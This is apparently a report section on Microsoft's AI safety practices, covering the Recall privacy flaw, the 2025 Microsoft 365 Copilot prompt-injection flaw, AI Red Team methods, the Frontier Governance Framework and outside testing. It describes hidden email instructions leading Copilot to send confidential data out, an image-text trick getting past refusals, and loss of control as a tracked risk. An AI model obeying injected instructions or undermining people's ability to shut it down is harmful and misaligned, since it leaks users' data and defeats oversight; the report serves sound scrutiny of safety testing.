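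Before the machines went on sale, Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher and former Microsoft employee, showed that Recall kept the text from the snapshots in an unencrypted database. Malicious software running on the computer could copy the database and obtain a searchable history of what the owner had read and typed. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, released a tool that extracted the data automatically. The UK's data protection regulator had already begun asking Microsoft about the feature.

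In Microsoft's defence, malicious software on a computer can already steal a great deal, and disk encryption protected Recall's database while the machine was off. Microsoft's designers may have considered the risk and accepted it. But Recall gathered months of private activity in one place, including messages the user had since deleted elsewhere, and competent security reviewers should have examined what a thief could do with it. Either the review was inadequate or someone overruled it, and Microsoft has not disclosed enough to show which.

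Microsoft responded on 7 June by making Recall optional, adding encryption and requiring users to prove their identity before opening the collection of screenshots. On 13 June it postponed the general release so that Insiders could test the feature first. In September it described a new design that isolated the data in a protected part of the system. This time it also gave an account of the testing, saying that an internal team had spent months reviewing the design and trying to break in, and that an outside security company had done its own review. Insiders received the feature in November 2024, and Microsoft released it more widely in April 2025.

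Microsoft had therefore been able to do this work, and chose to publish an account of it after outsiders had embarrassed the company. It still deserves some credit. It withdrew a flagship feature five days before the planned launch, at some commercial cost, and then released it in a limited preview, the kind of staged release it had recommended. Testers still found faults during that preview. In December 2024 the website Tom's Hardware showed that a filter meant to keep out sensitive information missed some credit card and social security numbers.

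### The Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw

In June 2025 the security company Aim disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2025-32711) that Microsoft rated critical. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later drew on that email while answering an unrelated question, it could follow the instructions and send confidential information out of the company, without the employee clicking on anything.

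The attack used prompt injection, which Microsoft had named in October 2023 as an example of what its red team looks for. The product had also been released in stages, first to 20 companies and then to about 600 in an early-access programme, before general sale. The founder of the AI Red Team later wrote that his team had tested every flagship Copilot. Microsoft had also built filters to detect injected instructions, but the attack got past them by combining several weaknesses, which a tester could miss even when looking hard for prompt injection.

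However, Microsoft had received a similar report in January 2024, when the researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot gather private data and conceal it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft had fixed that problem by July. Its testers therefore knew well before 2025 that Copilot could treat an email's contents as a command. The fix did not remove the cause, which is that language models receive instructions and documents as the same kind of text, and developers have no dependable way to make a model keep them apart.

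The reporting channel worked much as Microsoft had described it to the UK government. Aim told Microsoft privately and withheld the details until the flaw was fixed. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything, and said it knew of no affected customers. By Aim's account, the fix took about five months, a long time for a critical flaw in a product with access to company email. It took that long partly because Microsoft found related problems while fixing the first.

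## Published rules and Microsoft's own models, 2024 to 2026

In October 2023 Microsoft gave the UK government no test figures or capability thresholds, and did not say what would follow a bad result. It has since published some information on all three. It has also begun to train its own large models, so its 2023 plan to bring in outside testers for such models now applies.

### Counting tests and reviews

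Microsoft's May 2024 transparency report did not say how many operations the AI Red Team had carried out. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) gave the first annual figure, 67 operations on Copilots and models in 2024. These covered every flagship model that Microsoft added to Azure OpenAI and every release of Phi, its family of small language models. The team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, according to Microsoft's 2026 report.

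Microsoft conducts far more pre-release reviews, in which specialists check how a product team has handled risks. Teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026. In the later period Microsoft also reviewed more than 450 "sensitive uses", meaning systems that could affect a person's legal status or opportunities, cause serious injury or restrict human rights.

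These totals don't show what share of high-risk products the AI Red Team tested, and Microsoft's accounts of the team's work don't say how many products it classed as high risk. Dividing operations by reviews would be misleading, because a review may concern one small feature and an operation may cover several products. Reviews nearly doubled while operations rose by only about half, so the team's growth doesn't prove that its coverage widened.

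In principle, the AI Red Team tests every high-risk product. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), an answer to a questionnaire for AI developers, says that the team manually tests the models and products designated as high risk. Developers generally test the rest themselves, and Microsoft reviews that work before launch. This is firmer than the October 2023 wording, when Microsoft was still "implementing processes" for such testing. The team's coverage depends on which products are designated high risk. By 2026, employees answered a few factual questions about a product and software assigned the requirements, with quality checks on the result. Microsoft gives no error rate for this sorting.

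Microsoft has published more results than it did for Bing Chat. In 2023 NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, tried to make the image tool Microsoft Designer illustrate false political stories. Microsoft reported that about 12% of the 275 pictures were problematic. After changing its safeguards, Microsoft reran the failed prompts itself and put the figure at 3.6%. The improvement on new prompts was probably smaller, because Microsoft had already seen the ones it retested.

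Phi-4, released from December 2024 onward, inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. Microsoft said that a system message telling it not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. This is useful, but anyone can download Phi and run it without the message. For Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, Microsoft reported "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks but gave no rates.

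Microsoft also wrote that every AI incident in 2024 involved malicious use and that none came from a malfunction or ordinary use. Microsoft must therefore not have counted the Copilot Designer pictures that Shane Jones reported that year as an incident, so the claim depends heavily on how it defines the term.

### How the AI Red Team works

The team described its methods in a January 2025 paper, *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. For each operation, the testers identify the system, the person using or attacking it, the technique, the weakness that lets the technique work, and the resulting harm. The person need not be hostile. One case study examined how a chatbot responded to a user in distress, and another examined the gender of the people an image generator drew when the prompt didn't specify one.

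The testers advise starting from the harm a particular product could cause and working back to ways of causing it. They found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one case, writing instructions onto an image got past a model's refusals. They use PyRIT, which the team built and released publicly, to send many variations of a prompt and score the answers. People still have to decide what counts as harmful, particularly in specialist subjects and in languages other than English.

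The team wrote in the paper that red teaming can't replace systematic measurement, that securing AI systems will never be complete, and that the realistic aim is to make attacks more costly. A finished operation therefore shows that skilled people looked for problems, not that the product was safe. Because the paper is about methods, readers can't use it to trace individual findings to release decisions.

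One release decision became public. In August 2025 Tom Warren reported in The Verge that Microsoft was offering Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, only in a private preview for selected Azure customers, after Microsoft's red team found serious problems with it in July. Microsoft had brought the previous version, Grok 3, to Azure quickly in May. It made Grok 4 more widely available in late September, with Microsoft's content filters on by default.

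This is the best public example of Microsoft's testers restricting a release, but other factors may have contributed. Grok had praised Hitler on the social network X in July, which might have made a company hesitate whatever its testers found. Microsoft also had less to lose by delaying Grok 4, which came from an outside supplier, than by delaying Copilot.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises on severe risks. Those promises led to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, first published in February 2025 and revised a year later. Microsoft uses it to track five capabilities. The original three are helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, helping with serious cyberattacks, and doing expert work autonomously, including AI research.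 The 2026 revision added loss of control, where a model undermines people's ability to direct it or shut it down, and large-scale harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

Microsoft first runs inexpensive tests, which it calls leading indicators, of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. A model that is poor at all of these is unlikely to help a weapons designer much, so Microsoft can rule it out early. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model passes can't distinguish between them. Staff run the tests during and after the main training, after the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and before deployment, and repeat them at least every six months.

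If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply. Testers try to get as much out of it as a real attacker with similar resources could, by training it further on the dangerous task, connecting it to tools or running several copies together. They then rate the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability, before counting any safeguards.

| Capability | High | Critical |
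|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Meaningful help for an expert with a novel threat, or for a moderately skilled person with a known one | Meaningful help for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or much lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one |
| Cyberattacks | Meaningful help for a low-to-medium-skilled attacker with highly disruptive attacks | Meaningful help for a low-skilled attacker in exploiting major weaknesses, or effective new strategies for experts against hardened targets |
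| Autonomy | Several days' worth of general work, with errors corrected along the way, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Full automation of AI research and development at a fraction of the human cost |

Microsoft can release a model rated high or critical only after further review, stronger security, and safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or low in a second assessment. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then decide whether to deploy the model. They must have a written case that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Microsoft says it will pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce the risk enough.

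The framework improves on the 2023 statement because outsiders can now argue that a model belongs in a particular row. They still can't settle the argument, because most of the thresholds depend on "meaningful uplift", which Microsoft doesn't quantify. The autonomy row comes closest to the "specific, testable observations" that the UK government had suggested. Microsoft also gives no benchmark score at which the deeper assessment begins, and it has no thresholds yet for loss of control or manipulation because it is still researching how to test for them.

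When rating a model, testers also consider how much it adds to tools people already have, including models anyone can download. This is sensible, since a model that adds nothing new adds little risk. But the same model could receive a lower rating a year later just because a competitor had released something equally dangerous.

Microsoft's two descriptions of the 2026 revision are hard to reconcile. Microsoft wrote in its transparency report that the changes did not reflect shifts in operational policy, but the framework's change log lists a new scope and a new timetable for repeating deeper assessments. Both could be accurate if Microsoft changed its practice before it changed the text.

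The scope matters because most of the frontier models in Microsoft's products have come from OpenAI. Microsoft runs the first tests on models that fall under frontier AI laws in the European Union, California or New York, and on models it has substantially retrained. Retraining counts as substantial only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Putting an OpenAI model into Copilot with lighter changes would not meet that threshold. The laws could still bring such a model under the framework, but Microsoft says the framework governs frontier models that it develops itself. The remaining checks on OpenAI's models are OpenAI's own testing, Microsoft's red teaming and product reviews, and the joint board if it still operates.

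### Outside testing of the MAI models

Microsoft promised outside testing of its own models in July 2023, and in May 2024 it was still building the capacity to do this. By 2026 Microsoft reported that over the past year it had worked with ten firms with general expertise in AI risk, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It had also started a red-teaming alliance with 18 universities.

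These numbers show that the capacity now exists, but they don't measure how thoroughly outsiders tested any particular model. Under the framework, employees independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders. Outsiders sometimes test the model directly and sometimes only review tests Microsoft has already run.

Microsoft's AI division trains the MAI models, so they are an obvious place to check the promise. The division launched MAI-Image-1, an image generator, in autumn 2025, and Microsoft published a model card and a detailed account of the testing. The team first tested the model without filters, and it produced some harmful pictures. They switched on the filters, tested them with their own adversarial prompts, added more detectors and then ran a public benchmark. They also found that the model might add children to a scene unprompted, such as a picture of people on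 a trampoline. They made the filter stricter and accepted that it would block some harmless pictures.

That last check addressed the type of problem Jones had reported. But the account mentions no outside red team, and using a public benchmark is not the same as letting outside experts look for failures. For the successor, MAI-Image-2, staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures by hand and found "a very small number" that were potentially harmful. Microsoft called these cases ambiguous and did not give the number, but even one in 2,000 would mean 500 in every million pictures.

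MAI-Thinking-1, a general reasoning model, is a more important test because the 2023 promise concerned highly capable models. Microsoft first offered it privately to selected customers and opened a public preview in August 2026. The public documents include Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* and a technical report. The report covers safety red-teaming, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a Chinese-language blog post by zrss. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* says that developers trained the model to avoid both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and weighted the errors by their potential harm. Microsoft's 2026 transparency report lists harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse as the main concerns for this model. The company does not say in that passage whether any of its outside partners tested the model.

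It is also unclear whether the model was large enough for the framework to apply automatically. According to zrss, it uses 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the thresholds in California and New York are higher. Later training adds to the total and could take it past the EU threshold. Microsoft could also have run the assessment without being legally required to.

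The published limits on the model's use are more specific. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1*, a catalogue page for customers, warns that the company did not evaluate the model for fully autonomous agents that act on untrusted outside material without human oversight or other controls. Untrusted material made the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot possible. The warning helps developers, but it leaves them to test one of the riskier uses themselves.

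### The joint board after the new agreements

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly whether the Deployment Safety Board still operates. In May 2024, seven months after the October 2023 statement, Microsoft named OpenAI's alignment research and preparedness framework and its own Responsible AI Standard as the safety basis of the partnership, but did not mention the board.

The companies have since rewritten their partnership twice. The October 2025 agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with other partners. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft did not say what the guardrails were or who would set them. The April 2026 amendment ended the exclusivity of Microsoft's licence and let OpenAI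 offer all its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026).

Neither announcement mentions the board. That is weak evidence that the board has closed, since a summary of commercial terms would not normally list safety committees. The new terms give OpenAI less reason to let Microsoft help decide on its releases, but Microsoft still has a reason to want a review because it still puts OpenAI's models in its products.

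OpenAI has a separate Safety and Security Committee. The *sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, says the committee "supposedly" has the power to halt a release. Even if the committee uses that power, it is not the joint review that Microsoft described in 2023, because it belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent.

### What outsiders can check

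Wang and colleagues used published documents to score companies on their White House commitments. Microsoft's 73.3% corresponds to 22 of the 30 indicators. All indicators count equally, so missing the point for red teaming across every risk area lowered Microsoft's score by 3.3 percentage points. A company that did poorly on testing could make up the loss by publishing more about something else.

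Scores of this kind can show that a policy exists and give outsiders something to hold the company to, but they can't show that employees followed it. An assessor working from Microsoft's documents would have given the company credit for the review process it had in 2022 without learning about the India test.

Government testing could supply some of the missing evidence. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test its models before deployment. It also has an agreement with the UK's AI Security Institute. Microsoft says evaluators with national security expertise can examine how its models and systems respond to misuse and attempts to bypass their safeguards, then suggest improvements. Its description includes no power for the evaluators to block a release and no commitment by anyone to publish the findings.

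OpenAI's models may receive similar scrutiny. In June 2026 the company said it would follow a voluntary executive order on government review before release (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). If it does, an outside body will review some of the models used in Microsoft's products, whether or not the joint board still meets.

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to keep people in control of very capable AI and to guide the division's models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). In an interview in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), the division's head, Mustafa Suleyman, called on leading AI companies to coordinate on safety, which he said would mean telling third parties how capable their models are.
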